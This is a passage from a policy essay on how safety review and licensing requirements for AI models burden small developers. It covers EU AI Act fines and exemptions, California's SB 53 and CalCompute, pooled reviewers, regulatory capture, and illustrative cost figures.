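| Pooled reviewers | Search costs and repeated reviews | Queues, and one mistake affects everyone |
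| Free public testing | The largest fee | Depends on a government budget and on available testers |

Exemptions for open-source models make sense because openness has benefits and the developers often earn nothing from the model. The AI Act exempts them from some documentation requirements, but not if the model poses a systemic risk. That limit is essential because if the virus-shell group could avoid review by publishing the weights, the exemption would encourage it to do that instead of offering the hosted access its reviewers recommended.

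The EU treats small companies more lightly in several ways. The AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for the most serious violations. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) explains that small and medium-sized companies face whichever limit is lower, so one with a turnover of €2 million would pay at most €140,000. According to *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), small companies also get simplified templates, a help desk and priority in "sandboxes", programmes in which a regulator supervises the trial of a new system. Advice may help them as much as an exemption. In a Commission survey of companies that had promised to comply early, 72% said that putting all the guidance in one place would help most.

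Automated tools already offer some of this advice. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) describes online services that ask developers about their systems and report which duties apply. They appeal to small companies and individual programmers, who often lack legal expertise. But these services depend on the developers' answers, and developers who don't know their model could help a poisoner won't mention that risk.

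Discounts help less than they appear to. A 20% reduction would cut the invented $250,000 review from 12.5% of the laboratory's budget to 10%. For the laboratory to pay the same share as the $10 billion company, the price would have to fall to $50, and at that price it makes more sense to charge nothing.

Pooled reviewers and free testing help more, because they also reduce staff time. A laboratory could rely on one review wherever it released its model, much as American hospitals now accept a single ethics board's decision on a shared trial. Free, shared DNA-screening software can spare small suppliers the cost of building their own. However, Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor who works for several companies might leak one company's secrets to another. Reviewers in a pool would therefore need to declare which competing groups they work with.

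Governments could also lend computing power. SB 53 provides for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that the University of California might run. According to a California Legislature analysis, the cost to the university is unknown but potentially significant. If the state built the cluster, a small group could run its safety tests there, though it would still need someone who knew which tests to run.

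### Does review entrench large companies?

Opponents of licensing and compulsory review often warn of regulatory capture, in which companies influence their regulators until the rules serve the companies. A large AI developer can gain this influence without bribery, because it employs many of the people who understand the technology and can send them to every consultation. It can also afford to meet a requirement that would put a smaller competitor out of business.

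People also move between the two sides. *Trust but Verify*, by Ziosi and 12 co-authors, advises California on applying SB 53, including which companies the law should cover. It discloses that one author has since joined Anthropic and another has joined the state office that receives developers' incident reports. An adviser to the project has joined OpenAI. All three moved after doing the work, and such moves are hard to avoid in a field this small, but a six-person laboratory has nobody to spare for them.

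The history of SB 53 only partly supports the capture theory. A California Assembly analysis lists Anthropic among the bill's supporters, but the law is a poor way to burden smaller rivals because its heaviest duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million. Anthropic might still benefit if the law makes its large competitors adopt practices that it already follows. The analysis also lists changes that made the bill easier on developers, such as a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

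The data protection evidence is more worrying because concentration happened there without anyone having to intend it. Lawmakers applied similar duties to everyone, and the fixed costs of compliance weighed more heavily on small firms. Rules that vary with size avoid this but give officials a new kind of power. India's data protection law reserves its heaviest duties for large data processors that the government designates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls this the correct structure but warns that the government might use the power to designate firms for other purposes. Licensing AI models raises the same worry.

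Better release procedures could open up research, as Ovadya and Whittlestone expected, and this is one reply to the charge of concentration. In synthetic media, they note, the researchers behind Face2Face and many similar systems did not publish their code, while others published code but deliberately made it hard for non-experts to use. Without a shared service to host its model and vet users, a small group mostly has to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

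Whether this reply succeeds depends largely on the price of review and vetting. Imagine 100 small groups with risky models, of which 70 would publish and 30 would hold back if there were no review system. If the government made each group pay for a $250,000 review, perhaps half of the 70 would give up, leaving 35 releases. If review and vetting were free, perhaps five of the 70 would give up over the paperwork, but 20 of the other 30 might now offer their models to vetted users, making 85 releases. These numbers are invented and don't account for releases that reviewers would advise against, but they illustrate how similar safety checks could halve the work small groups share or increase it by a fifth.

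The reply has little force for a group that would have published anyway and whose model turns out to be harmless. Review can only slow that group down, so the screening form needs to be short and the deadline for full reviews firm. The reply also holds only if the service has spare capacity. If testers spend all their time on frontier models, the researcher with the expiring contract could be worse off with a free service and a six-month queue than with a fee she could find a grant to cover.

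As with audits, money should be less of an obstacle than staff. Doing the $143,000 of work in the table for fifty small groups a year would cost about $7.2 million before any savings from sharing. The largest developers could easily pay this, but they would then be funding reviews of possible competitors, so the money should go through an independent fund, as it did in Gujarat.
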